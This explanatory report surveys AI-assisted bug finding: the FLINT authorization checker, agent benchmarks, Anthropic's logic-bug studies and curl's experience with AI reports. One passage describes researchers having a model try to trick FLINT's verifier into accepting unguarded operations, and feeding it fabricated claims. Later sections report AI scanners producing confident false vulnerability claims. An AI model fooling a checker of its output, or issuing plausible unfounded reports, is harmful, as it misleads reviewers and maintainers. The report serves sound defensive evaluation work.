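None of the values comes from the stored token, so the check can't depend on who owns it. Taint analysis only checks whether a value may come from an untrusted source, and the two values from the caller's account would pass that test. FLINT has to determine whether each value belongs to the caller or the record, because a sound ownership check needs one of each.

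The platform's endpoint for replacing a token checks ownership correctly, by loading the token with a query that also requires the owner to match the caller. Passing the stored token to the permission library wouldn't be enough, because the platform's default rule for managing tokens doesn't check ownership. FLINT would probably fail to flag an endpoint that relied on that rule, because it treats any permission function given the right caller and record as applying the right policy.

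### How FLINT divides the work

FLINT uses a language model to propose facts about the code and an ordinary program, called the verifier, to decide which of them count:

1. The model lists the application's endpoints. For each one, FLINT collects the handler, the checks attached to its declaration, and the functions it calls, to a depth of two calls.
2. The model writes a certificate, which lists every operation on a record that the request selects and every statement that supposedly restricts the caller. Each entry quotes a line of code. The model gives no opinion on whether the endpoint is vulnerable.
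3. The verifier confirms that the quoted lines exist, traces the origin of the values in each claimed check, and tests the check against the conditions.
4. The verifier follows the paths through the code and calculates how much authority the caller has when each operation takes effect.
5. If an operation still lacks a sufficient check, the verifier fetches more code and tells the model what is missing. The model may reply with another check, which has to pass the same tests.

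For the token endpoint, the model first listed the deletion but no permission check. The verifier then supplied the service's code and objected, and the model defended the deletion by citing the call to the permission library. The verifier traced the values in the description and rejected this defence, so the deletion stayed in the report.

The verifier accepts the model's list of operations without proof but requires proof of every check, because wrongly accepting a check does more harm than wrongly listing an operation. If the model lists an operation that needs no protection, a reviewer reads an unnecessary report and dismisses it. If the verifier accepted a check that doesn't work, FLINT would clear the endpoint and nobody would have a reason to look at it again.

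FLINT does not check operations that the model leaves out of the certificate, so it can still miss a flaw. In a test on whole applications, 10 of the 335 handlers that FLINT cleared called code that might contain an omitted operation.

Where two paths meet, the verifier keeps the lower of their authority levels and ignores any path that has already ended the request. Consider this condition:

```python
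if invoice.owner_id == current_user.id or request.args.get("force"):
    delete(invoice)
```

The ownership check would give the caller full authority, but the caller can choose the other alternative, which gives none. The minimum is therefore 0, below the 2 that a deletion needs. If the alternative were `current_user.is_admin`, the verifier would ignore it, because the caller can't set that value.

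Sometimes the verifier can't decide whether a claimed check works, for example when the check calls a function in a library whose code is unavailable. It therefore calculates the authority twice. The lower estimate, a⁻, counts only the checks it has verified, and the higher one, a⁺, also counts the undecided ones from the original certificate. In simplified form, the verdict is:

| Result | Verdict |
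|---|---|
| a⁻ ≥ need | Cleared |
| a⁺ < need | Definite finding |
| Anything else | A lead for a reviewer to investigate |

Yang and colleagues prove that a false claim can clear an operation only if it passes verification. They tested whether any would with 2,926 fabricated claims that cited real code, and none cleared an operation known to be unguarded. They also had a model try to get the verifier to accept every disputed operation. Its first attempt cleared 3 of 34 known flaws, and they added rules to close the gaps. The final verifier withstood all the recorded attempts, but one of them had exposed a gap in an earlier version that they had declared final, so other gaps may remain.

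### The test on 69 repaired endpoints

To compare FLINT with other tools, Yang and colleagues collected 69 endpoints from 35 repositories, each in two versions, before and after a public repair. A tool separates a pair if it flags the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The percentages are averages over repositories, because one repository supplied 15 of the pairs.

| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs separated |
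|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| FLINT's model, asked directly | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

Claude Code, Codex CLI and FLINT all ran on the same DeepSeek model in this test, so the differences among the last four rows come from how each system used the model. The model saw the same selection of code as FLINT when asked directly, while the agents could search the whole repository. CodeQL again scored zero because it has no IDOR query for these languages, and it did not run on the Go code at all. Semgrep's rules flagged almost the same share of vulnerable and repaired versions, so they were not detecting the flaws.

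The agents outperformed FLINT even though FLINT had the advantage of being developed on these same endpoints, where Yang and colleagues turned the failures they saw into general rules. They attribute most of the gap to repaired code, where FLINT still reports an operation if it can't verify the new check, while an agent judges the check to be sufficient. This explanation fits Claude Code, which flagged less than half as many repaired versions as FLINT, but Codex CLI's lead comes mainly from catching more of the vulnerable versions.

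FLINT was better at identifying the exact fault. On 41 flawed endpoints, it located the abused operation in 28, compared with 23 for Codex CLI and 21 for Claude Code. Codex CLI flagged 40 of the endpoints and Claude Code 34, against 33 for FLINT, but the two agents more often gave the wrong reason. Both agents found the flaw in the token endpoint that the model had missed when asked directly. The choice of flaws probably favours FLINT, because Yang and colleagues found them while building and using it.

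### Checks that almost match the repair

A tool could pass the paired test by noticing that the repaired version contains an extra check, without judging whether the check works. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues changed one line in each of 33 repairs so that the check remained but the flaw returned. They compared the tools on the 31 altered repairs for which every tool gave an answer:

| Change to the repair | Cases | Model asked directly | FLINT | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
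|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a weaker permission | 19 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Checks someone other than the caller | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Records the failure but continues | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| **All flaws detected** | 31 | 14 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| **Detected, with the real repair cleared** | 31 | 10 | 18 | 24 | 23 |

Without help, the model flagged almost every check that failed to stop the request, but only 4 of the 19 checks that required too weak a permission. Deciding whether permission to view a workspace should also cover its logs or secrets requires knowing the application's policy. FLINT mostly takes the strength of a permission from the model's description, and lowers it if the permission's name contains a word such as "read" or "view". Two of its misses involved permissions whose names contained no such word. The agents again did best, although their lead over FLINT in flaws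 detected could be due to chance.

None of the alterations made a check protect the wrong record, so the test leaves out the most common failure that Yang and colleagues found in real applications. They partly make up for this by including 32 real flaws in which an existing check failed to protect the operation. FLINT located the operation in 18 of these, Codex CLI in 15 and Claude Code in 12, but these differences could also be due to chance.

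### What each part of FLINT contributes

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the 69 pairs with parts of FLINT removed or replaced:

| Version of FLINT | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Believes the model's certificate | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| Ignores where a check stands in the code | 72.5% | 17.1% | 61.1% |
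| No second round of questions | 85.2% | 30.8% | 59.2% |
| A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

Verification matters most. When FLINT accepted the certificate without checking it, it separated barely more pairs than the model did when prompted directly. Structuring the claims therefore achieves little unless something tests them.

Following the paths has a more mixed effect. It caught 12 more vulnerable versions, in which a valid check came after the operation or on another branch, but it also raised more false alarms on repaired code, so the share of pairs separated hardly changed. The rule that rejects the token endpoint's description made no difference to the 69 pairs and accounts for only one of the 41 discovered flaws. The example explains the method well, but the mistake it shows seems to be unusual.

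The larger model did worse, mainly because its certificates were less complete. It listed no operations in 22 of 141 certificates, compared with 6 for the smaller model. The prompts may partly explain the gap, since Yang and colleagues wrote them while using the smaller model.

Small differences in this table may be due to chance, because the model writes a different certificate each time. When Yang and colleagues generated a second set of certificates, FLINT again flagged 61 vulnerable versions, but it flagged 34 repaired versions instead of 21. The benefit of the second round of questions is well within that variation.

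### The 112 new flaws

Yang and colleagues also ran FLINT on 57 popular open-source applications and confirmed 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of them. They counted a flaw only after reproducing it on their own copy of the application, and they reported all 112 to the developers.

| Cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The check concerns the wrong record | 41 |
| No check | 40 |
| The request chooses which user to check | 12 |
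| A failed check doesn't stop the request | 9 |
| The permission is too weak | 5 |
| The check covers only some of the requested records | 4 |
| The request sets a record's owner | 1 |

A tool that looked only for endpoints without a permission check would miss the 72 flaws outside the second row. Most of the flaws (82) let users read data, and the others let them change, delete or create it.

FLINT found one flaw by comparing endpoints that handle the same type of record. The application checked who owned a comment before letting a user edit or delete it, but not before letting a user restore a deleted one. The developers have confirmed the flaw. RoleCast used the same idea of comparing endpoints in 2011, but FLINT counts a neighbouring check only if the verifier has confirmed that it works.

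The 112 flaws come with no matching count of false alarms. A separate run on five whole applications gives some idea of the effort involved. FLINT cleared 335 of 786 handlers and reported a definite finding in 385, or 49%, which is too many for most teams to review. It therefore ranks its findings, placing near the top those for which the model itself concedes the flaw and describes how someone could abuse it. Yang and colleagues read the 24 findings in that category:

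| Assessment | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real or plausible | 8 |
| Real but with little effect | 7 |
| Wrong | 9 |

FLINT reported all five flaws that were already known in these applications, but two of them were lower in the ranking.

### Why agents did well when told where to look

Claude Code and Codex CLI succeeded in the test by Yang and colleagues, while the undirected agent in the test by Duarte and colleagues found only 3 of 30 flaws. The main difference is that Yang and colleagues told the agents which endpoint to examine, so each agent could concentrate on following that endpoint's calls. The two tests also used different models and different flaws, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much naming the endpoint helped.

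Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using stronger models than either test. It gives F1 scores on IDOR flaws when Semgrep's product directed a model to each endpoint and when the model searched the code with only a general prompt:

| Model | Directed to endpoints | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 28% |

These figures come from a single run by a company that sells the directed version, and they are carelessly labelled. The row for Opus with a general prompt is marked "Opus 4.8/4.7", and a leftover note in the GPT-5.5 row shows that somebody guessed which agent software it used. The gaps are large enough to suggest a real effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

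In Semgrep's later comparison, Claude Security with a Mythos model found far fewer of the known flaws than Semgrep's own product, but 80.1% of its reports were correct, against 57.5% for Semgrep's. Its weakness therefore seems to be missed flaws rather than incorrect reports, as it was for the undirected agent.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models find vulnerable files, separately from how well they judge the code. Each of 27 models received a repository and a general description of one type of weakness, and had to name the files that contained it. The 500 tasks came from real flaws of many kinds, and the correct answers were the program files that developers changed to fix them. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, had an average F1 score of 0.229, and in 38.4% of the tasks no model named a correct file.

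The test probably understates what current agents can do. Each model could run only 15 commands per repository, and newer models have since appeared. A repair may also change files that aren't vulnerable. Still, the same GPT-5.5 reached 61% in Semgrep's test when it received the endpoints one by one.

An application's owner could combine the two methods by listing the endpoints first and then having an agent check each one. Using Claude Code with the DeepSeek model, Yang and colleagues paid 0.19 yuan (about three US cents) per endpoint and waited a median of 167 seconds, four to five times FLINT's cost and model time. At those rates, checking all 786 handlers in the five applications would cost about 150 yuan and take roughly 36 hours in sequence, or much less in parallel. Reviewing the results would cost more, because Claude Code would raise nearly a hundred false alarms if it flagged safe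 handlers as often as it flagged repaired ones. FLINT's verifier might reduce that number or catch defences that the agent wrongly accepted, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the two together.

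## Logic errors outside web applications

Permission rules are only one kind of invariant. A compression library must return exactly the data that went in, and a compiler must reject the programs its language forbids. Software that breaks such a rule has a logic error, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work.

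*Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives a small example. An older version of a regular expression library searched `zabb` for the pattern `.abb|b` and returned `b`. It should have returned `zabb`, because the pattern's first alternative, any character followed by `abb`, matches the whole text. The library didn't crash, and `b` looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know which match the library should return.

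### Errors without a crash or a dangerous call

Developers often test such libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Watching for crashes cannot detect logic errors, in which the program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer.

A fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a way of telling whether an answer is right, to detect a logic error. One developer's fuzzer had no oracle and missed the regular expression error. matklad wrote a fuzzer with an oracle, and it found that error and another in the same version. matklad concedes that this is weak evidence, because it is easier to write a fuzzer for a bug you already know about.

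Source-to-sink rules have nothing to detect either. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, describes an example in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025). It concerns curl's code for TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol. Here is the error in simplified Python, followed by a sound version:

```python
def receive_file(transfer):
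    while not transfer.finished:
        packet, transfer.server = transfer.next_packet()
        transfer.save(packet)

def receive_file_repaired(transfer):
    while not transfer.finished:
        packet, sender = transfer.next_packet()
        if sender == transfer.server:
            transfer.save(packet)
```

The faulty version treats whoever sent the latest packet as the server, so another machine could supply part of the file. Both versions write network data to a file, as the program is meant to do. A taint rule therefore flags both versions or neither, depending on whether it reports this flow. The invariant concerns the program's state, because it requires the server's address to stay the same throughout a transfer.

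An expert who knew that invariant could write a query for it, and CodeQL already has one for locks that a program fails to release. As with permission rules, the hard part is knowing the invariant in advance. Hellerstein's *No Room for Bugs* (2026) gives the example of a program in which "every voter can only vote once".

### Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs

Anthropic's researchers tested whether a language model could discover these rules. They collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). Nine came from the database library SQLite, eight from the PNG library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli.

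The model received the source code from before the repair and submitted inputs that it expected to expose a bug. The researchers counted the bug as rediscovered if, for at least one submitted input x:

P_old(x) ≠ P_repaired(x)

The repaired program therefore served as the oracle only for scoring, after the run had ended. The model had to infer the invariant from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials. They ran each method three times per bug with Claude Mythos 5 and counted a bug as found if any run found it.

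| Method | What it involves | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | An agent reads the code and looks for broken rules | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | The model tries to prove the code correct, and a failed step points to a bug | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | A fuzzer generates inputs, and the model supplies checks | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model's help | An engine solves for inputs that break a rule | 0 | 13 |

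*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) omits that the model found the 13 bugs in the last row by reading the code while preparing the analysis, and that the engine confirmed only two of them. The result therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion that the simplest methods worked best. It doesn't show which of the two simple methods is better, since a difference of three bugs in the blind trials could easily be due to chance.

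Supplying the invariant nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs. With the invariant supplied, the model almost always found the violation. Working out the invariant was probably the main obstacle, although stating it also gives the model a strong hint about where to look.

Fuzzing found only one bug even when the model had the rule, so a missing oracle can't be the whole explanation. The inputs that expose these bugs may be rare. Tests based on stated rules can still work well elsewhere. In another project, Anthropic used an agent to write tests of general properties for popular Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, and found hundreds of potential bugs.

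The historical test measures recall under generous conditions. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run with no penalty for wrong guesses, so the scores don't measure false alarms. All four methods also rely on a language model, so the test can't measure how much models improve on a rule-based analyser.

Newer models did much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memorisation may account for part of the increase. The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and Antipov reports that newer models had memorised some of them.

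The models can't have found everything from memory. Across all the runs, they found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects. Developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127.

### New flaws in macOS, Linux, Rust and Caliptra

The researchers also searched current software. They used code review to find flaws in macOS and Caliptra, an open-source design for a hardware security module, and proofs to find flaws in Linux and Rust.

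| Software | Broken rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Ordinary users must not be able to change who owns system files | Apple fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6 |
| Caliptra | The firmware that the chip loads must be the firmware it checked | The developers fixed it |
| Linux eBPF verifier | The verifier must reject unsafe programs (more than 100 violations) | The developers are releasing fixes |
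| Rust compiler | Code that the compiler accepts as safe must not misuse memory (several dozen violations) | Some fixed, others open |

In the Caliptra flaw, the firmware could change after it was checked but before the chip loaded it, even if the check was correct. This resembles a redirect address that changes after the allowlist check.

The eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler both decide which programs are safe. eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, and the verifier inspects each one first. Rust is a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. For every program p, each checker should guarantee:

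accept(p) ⇒ safe(p)

In one of the eBPF flaws, which dates from 2020, the verifier applied a rule about pointers that are never null to a comparison of only 32 bits, so it accepted an unsafe memory read. Checkers like these may suit proofs especially well because the rule is clear from the start, as it was in the informed trials.

The evidence for individual flaws is good. Apple and the developers of Linux and Caliptra repaired the ones described here. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. Miri, a tool that checks Rust programs for such errors, also detects this one. Before filing the example, Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, got experienced Rust developers to check it. Other candidate flaws have not yet been checked.

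The totals for eBPF and Rust come from Anthropic, and reviewers may reject some of the reports. Anthropic doesn't regard the Rust errors as vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, and Rust already had about 178 similar issues open. Anthropic also chose the targets, so these successes don't show how often the methods would succeed on other software.

### What conventional analysers had missed in curl

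The evidence from curl is more independent, because its maintainers judge the reports and don't sell the tools. By 2025, they were compiling with strict warnings, fuzzing continuously and running several static analysers, including CodeQL and Coverity, and fixing every problem these reported. That autumn, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent them more than 200 further suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI-assisted analyser. Rogers later sent more lists, as did Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with a similar tool.

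Stenberg's examples include several errors that an analyser can recognise only if it knows what the code is supposed to do:

| Where the rule comes from | What the tool noticed |
|---|---|
| A comment | The comment called an argument optional, but the function crashed without it |
| The telnet protocol | curl didn't escape a byte that telnet reserves for commands |
| Good practice for TFTP | curl accepted packets from any sender during a transfer |

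In the first case, the code was right and the maintainers corrected the comment. A mismatch between code and comment shows that something is wrong, but not which of the two. Stenberg warns that outdated comments can also lead these tools to report errors that don't exist.

In the telnet error, values chosen by the user enter a message in which one byte has a special meaning, much as a visitor's text enters a SQL command. A conventional taint rule could catch this if somebody listed the telnet message as a sink and the escaping step as a sanitiser.

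Many of the other problems were familiar ones, such as mixed-up variables, confused return codes and memory leaks in rare situations. One leak had been in the code for over a decade. Conventional analysers also look for leaks, but they need a working build of the program, and curl can be built with very many combinations of optional libraries and operating systems. The AI-assisted tool read all the source code without building it. Stenberg considers this a main reason it found so much, so the results don't show how much came from a better understanding of the code.

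The order of the scans also matters. The maintainers had already fixed what the older analysers reported, so anything the AI-assisted tools found was bound to be something the older ones had missed. Nobody tested what the older analysers would find in code that only the AI-assisted tools had checked.

The lists eventually grew to 809 reports, of which about 15% led to fixes, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 17, 2025). The tools' precision was higher than 15%, because the maintainers also set aside real problems they considered too minor to fix.

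### Curl in 2026

AI-assisted tools have since become a routine part of curl's security work. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), Stenberg writes that they had led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg, who has worked through the results of both kinds of tool, considers them significantly better than any traditional analyser, though this is an expert's judgement and not a controlled comparison. Stenberg adds that the tools find new instances of known kinds of error but haven't reported a new kind.

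That post also describes a scan with Anthropic's Mythos, done without a static analyser. The scan reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others were limitations described in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, with few false alarms.

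Code can still contain flaws when a tool finds none. In August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle's tool had found six vulnerabilities within days of that post. Fort's company sells the tool, but Stenberg's post is public and dated.

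In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for important open-source projects, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had a precision of 91% for bugs of any kind but only 11% for vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for classifying a bug as a vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

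Whether a logic error is also a vulnerability depends on who can trigger it and what they gain. Models handled this same question of trust badly when judging CodeQL's alerts. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that AI tools are still bad at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs, though so are human reporters. Stenberg also notes that the bugs these tools find are usually ones no user has ever run into.

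Invented reports have almost disappeared, but accurate ones take longer to assess. Each takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), and curl received about ten a day for part of October. The maintainers now ask people to submit low- or medium-severity reports in public, where others can help assess them, a change that *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) attributes entirely to the volume of reports. Stenberg is also considering withdrawing curl from Anthropic's service if its findings remain so trivial.

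## How language models mislead reviewers

A wrong report from a language model usually reads as well as a correct one. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes documents from the network company Cisco that describe "fluent, confident, plausible vulnerability claims". Curl's maintainers need hours or days to assess each claim, and they receive no report of flaws that the model misses. These errors have several causes, and a remedy for one cause may not address another.

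### Searches that stop too soon

An agent chooses what to read next based on what it has already read, and it decides when to stop. It doesn't review code it never opens, but its final report may look the same as one from a thorough search. Duarte and colleagues' undirected agent, for example, usually stopped with most of its steps unused.

Li, Jiang and colleagues examined why the tools in their comparison missed known flaws. Of 110 memory-handling flaws in C and C++ programs, Codex missed 44 and Claude Code missed 45. In 40 of its misses, each agent had failed to recognise the functions involved or to examine where the program called them. Only a few misses came from faulty reasoning about code that the agent had examined.

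One of the missed flaws was in a Linux source file of more than 17,000 lines. A function there creates a message with `nlmsg_new` and sometimes returns without freeing it. Both agents searched the file for functions that might allocate memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one of them.

The researchers then gave four tools a list of each project's functions for allocating and freeing memory, and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks:

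| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |

When given the list, the agents found nearly all the leaks, so they could usually judge the code once they knew which functions mattered. CodeQL improved even more, because its built-in lists had the same gaps.

Stronger models still miss most flaws of some kinds. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on known IDOR flaws in four codebases. These are some of the results for models that received only a standard prompt:

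| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% |

DeepSeek had the highest precision and the lowest recall of the models tested. A reviewer who saw only its reports would find nearly all of them correct and might wrongly conclude that the search had been thorough.

Recall determines how much a clean scan should reassure anyone. Let q be the chance, before the scan, that a particular flaw is present, and let r be the tool's recall for flaws of that kind. If the tool doesn't report the flaw, the chance that it is there anyway is:

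q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

If q is 50%, silence from Claude Opus 5 lowers it to 38%, and silence from DeepSeek lowers it to 48%.

Semgrep sells a competing product, and its percentages don't all seem to refer to the same set of flaws. The post reports 144 known flaws, but no whole number out of 144 rounds to 6.7%, whereas 8 out of 119 does. Small differences between the models therefore mean little, although the low recall is consistent with Semgrep's other tests.

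Language models do better on narrower tasks. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, three leading models all identified a flawed function when they received the code one function at a time. Cloudflare, which runs a large web security service, recommends running hundreds of separate investigations, each with its own context window, and saving their results between runs. The program built around a model can matter more than the model itself. In Semgrep's August test, the recall of GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of 6.5 across three such programs.

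### Answers that change from run to run

A model's output is partly random, so an agent can open different files early in two runs and then investigate different parts of the code. Semgrep tested this in 2025 by having Claude Code look for IDOR flaws three times in each of three applications, using the same prompt.

The runs that produced 3, 6 and 11 findings were on the same application of about 60,000 lines. In the main experiment, Claude Code had reported ten IDOR flaws in that application, all of them real. The run with three findings therefore probably missed at least seven flaws that the same model could find. In a second application, only the first run found that a search function lacked a permission check. In a third, one run found a flaw in the user account code, while the others mostly examined different parts of the program.

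Semgrep attributes the variation partly to the same lossy summaries it blames for poor tracing, and partly to models getting worse at retrieving details as their context fills up. Its example is a proposed fix that didn't reuse the application's existing class for permission checks. The explanation is plausible, but Semgrep didn't test it. The number of findings varied most in the smallest of the three applications, where an agent should have lost the least context, although that application also contained many real flaws, which gave its results more room to vary.

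Answers that change between scans also cause errors in the software that teams use to track flaws. Many of these systems treat a flaw as gone if the latest scan doesn't report it. When a later scan finds it again, the system opens a second ticket for the same flaw.

Different models vary too. Echo, a company that sells secured open-source software, searched two Java libraries and one JavaScript package with three models: Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. According to Echo's announcement, published in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models raised 446 potential findings. Echo then removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, as Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains.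 That left 121 distinct issues:

| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three models | 1 |

Echo concludes that a defender who relies on one model may miss what an attacker finds with another. However, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that each model examined each project only once, so the comparison can't separate differences between models from the variation that Semgrep saw within a single model. Running one model three times on the same code would have provided a baseline.

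Some of the 121 issues are also wrong, and one model may not repeat another's mistakes. Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models rated high or critical. It confirmed 31 at high severity, but 11 did less damage than the model predicted and 13 didn't work. GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits for all three models' findings, so some of these verdicts may be wrong.

Agreement between models did not guarantee that a report was correct either. All three models initially reported eight issues in common, but only one of those issues passed Echo's filtering.

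Some differences between models seem to persist. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security company Vidoc tested two models on a known flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. One of Echo's examples shows how such differences can arise. Only Mythos found the flaw, because GLM-5.3 never opened the relevant code and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack.

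Repeating a scan helps with flaws that a model sometimes finds. If each run independently finds a flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Three runs raise a 30% chance of finding a flaw to 66%, but they raise a 2% chance only to 6%. Duarte and colleagues also gained little from repeated runs, because ABSENTIA found most of the flaws either every time or never. A second model may help more with flaws that the first consistently misses. In Echo's test, Mythos cost about $303 and the other two models together cost $52, so using all three cost only 17% more than Mythos alone. Echo benefits from recommending several models because it sells a service that runs them, but Cloudflare also reports that different models find different shares of the bugs. Each extra run also adds false alarms.

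### Tracing that stops at the nearest function

A function can look unsafe because the code that makes it safe is somewhere else. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a Linux function that allocates memory and, after an error, returns without freeing it. Claude Code reported a leak, but the calling function frees the memory. Claude Code also missed a real leak in ImageMagick, an image-processing program. It identified the line that frees the memory but overlooked an earlier return that skips that line.

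The study covered five specialised model-based tools, two general agents and four conventional analysers. To get credit for one of the known flaws, a tool had to report the vulnerable location. In the active projects, the researchers checked up to 300 warnings from each tool on each project. Combining the published counts gives these results for five of the tools:

| Tool | Known C and C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | False warnings in active projects |
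|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 103 of 131 (79%) |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 33 of 105 | 211 of 268 (79%) |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 704 of 829 (85%) |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 345 of 369 (93%) |

Codex did the model-based labelling of these warnings, including its own. People checked up to five true and five false labels for each tool on each project, which should have covered nearly all of Codex's 44 warnings. They agreed with 94% of the labels they checked across all tools, so the large gap between the two agents is probably real.

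The causes of the false warnings differed from tool to tool:

| Cause | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmless operation as dangerous, or a harmless value as untrusted | 42% | 16% |
| Losing context between functions | 19% | 36% |
| Overlooking a check, a sanitiser or a clean-up step | 18% | 9% |
| Following a route that the program's structure rules out | 15% | 16% |
| Ignoring conditions that rule a route out | 3% | 20% |

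Shallow tracing is thus at least as much a problem for CodeQL as for Claude Code. Across the whole study, misjudging the role of some point in the program was by far the most common cause, but that result needs some caution because IRIS with the old GPT-4 model supplied 44% of those cases. The researchers also considered this cause first and gave each warning only one cause, so a warning with this cause and another counted only under this one.

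A model can also combine pieces of code that never run together. The text editor Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and no copy of the program contains both. A model read two consecutive calls using that name as a call to the Haiku version followed by one to the Windows version, and based its warning on that impossible sequence.

Codex used its tools 32 times for each warning it reported, and Claude Code 21 times. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that this extra checking helps explain Codex's lower share of false warnings. But Claude Code used its tools more often in total, so it may just have reported suspicions that Codex would have dropped.

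Conventional analysis can help with the tracing. The flaws the agents missed tended to be in larger files, but file size had little effect on IRIS and a similar tool, which first use an analyser to reduce the code to a graph.

### Familiar names and familiar shapes

Models learn from code in which certain names and arrangements often accompany flaws, so they may react to these cues without working out what the code does. A reliable reviewer's verdict V should meet two conditions:

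| Change to program P | Required result |
|---|---|
| Rename its variables and functions consistently, giving P′ | V(P′) = V(P) |
| Repair the flaw, giving P* | V(P) = unsafe and V(P*) = safe |

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that renaming functions or variables could change the verdict of models of the time, and that these models often still flagged code as vulnerable after it was repaired. A repaired function usually looks much like the vulnerable one. It may contain the same risky call and differ only in one added line.

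Small models still often fail to recognise patched code as safe. Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review* describes a test by Aisle in which each model examined the same patched code three times. GPT-OSS-120B recognised it as safe every time, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral 2508 once, while the other models never did. GPT-5.2, a larger model, also flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version in most of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs.

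Agents that can read the surrounding code do much better. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex CLI on repaired endpoints, each agent wrongly flagged fewer than a quarter of them. Part of the improvement comes from fairer conditions, because a model given only a single function can't detect a check elsewhere.

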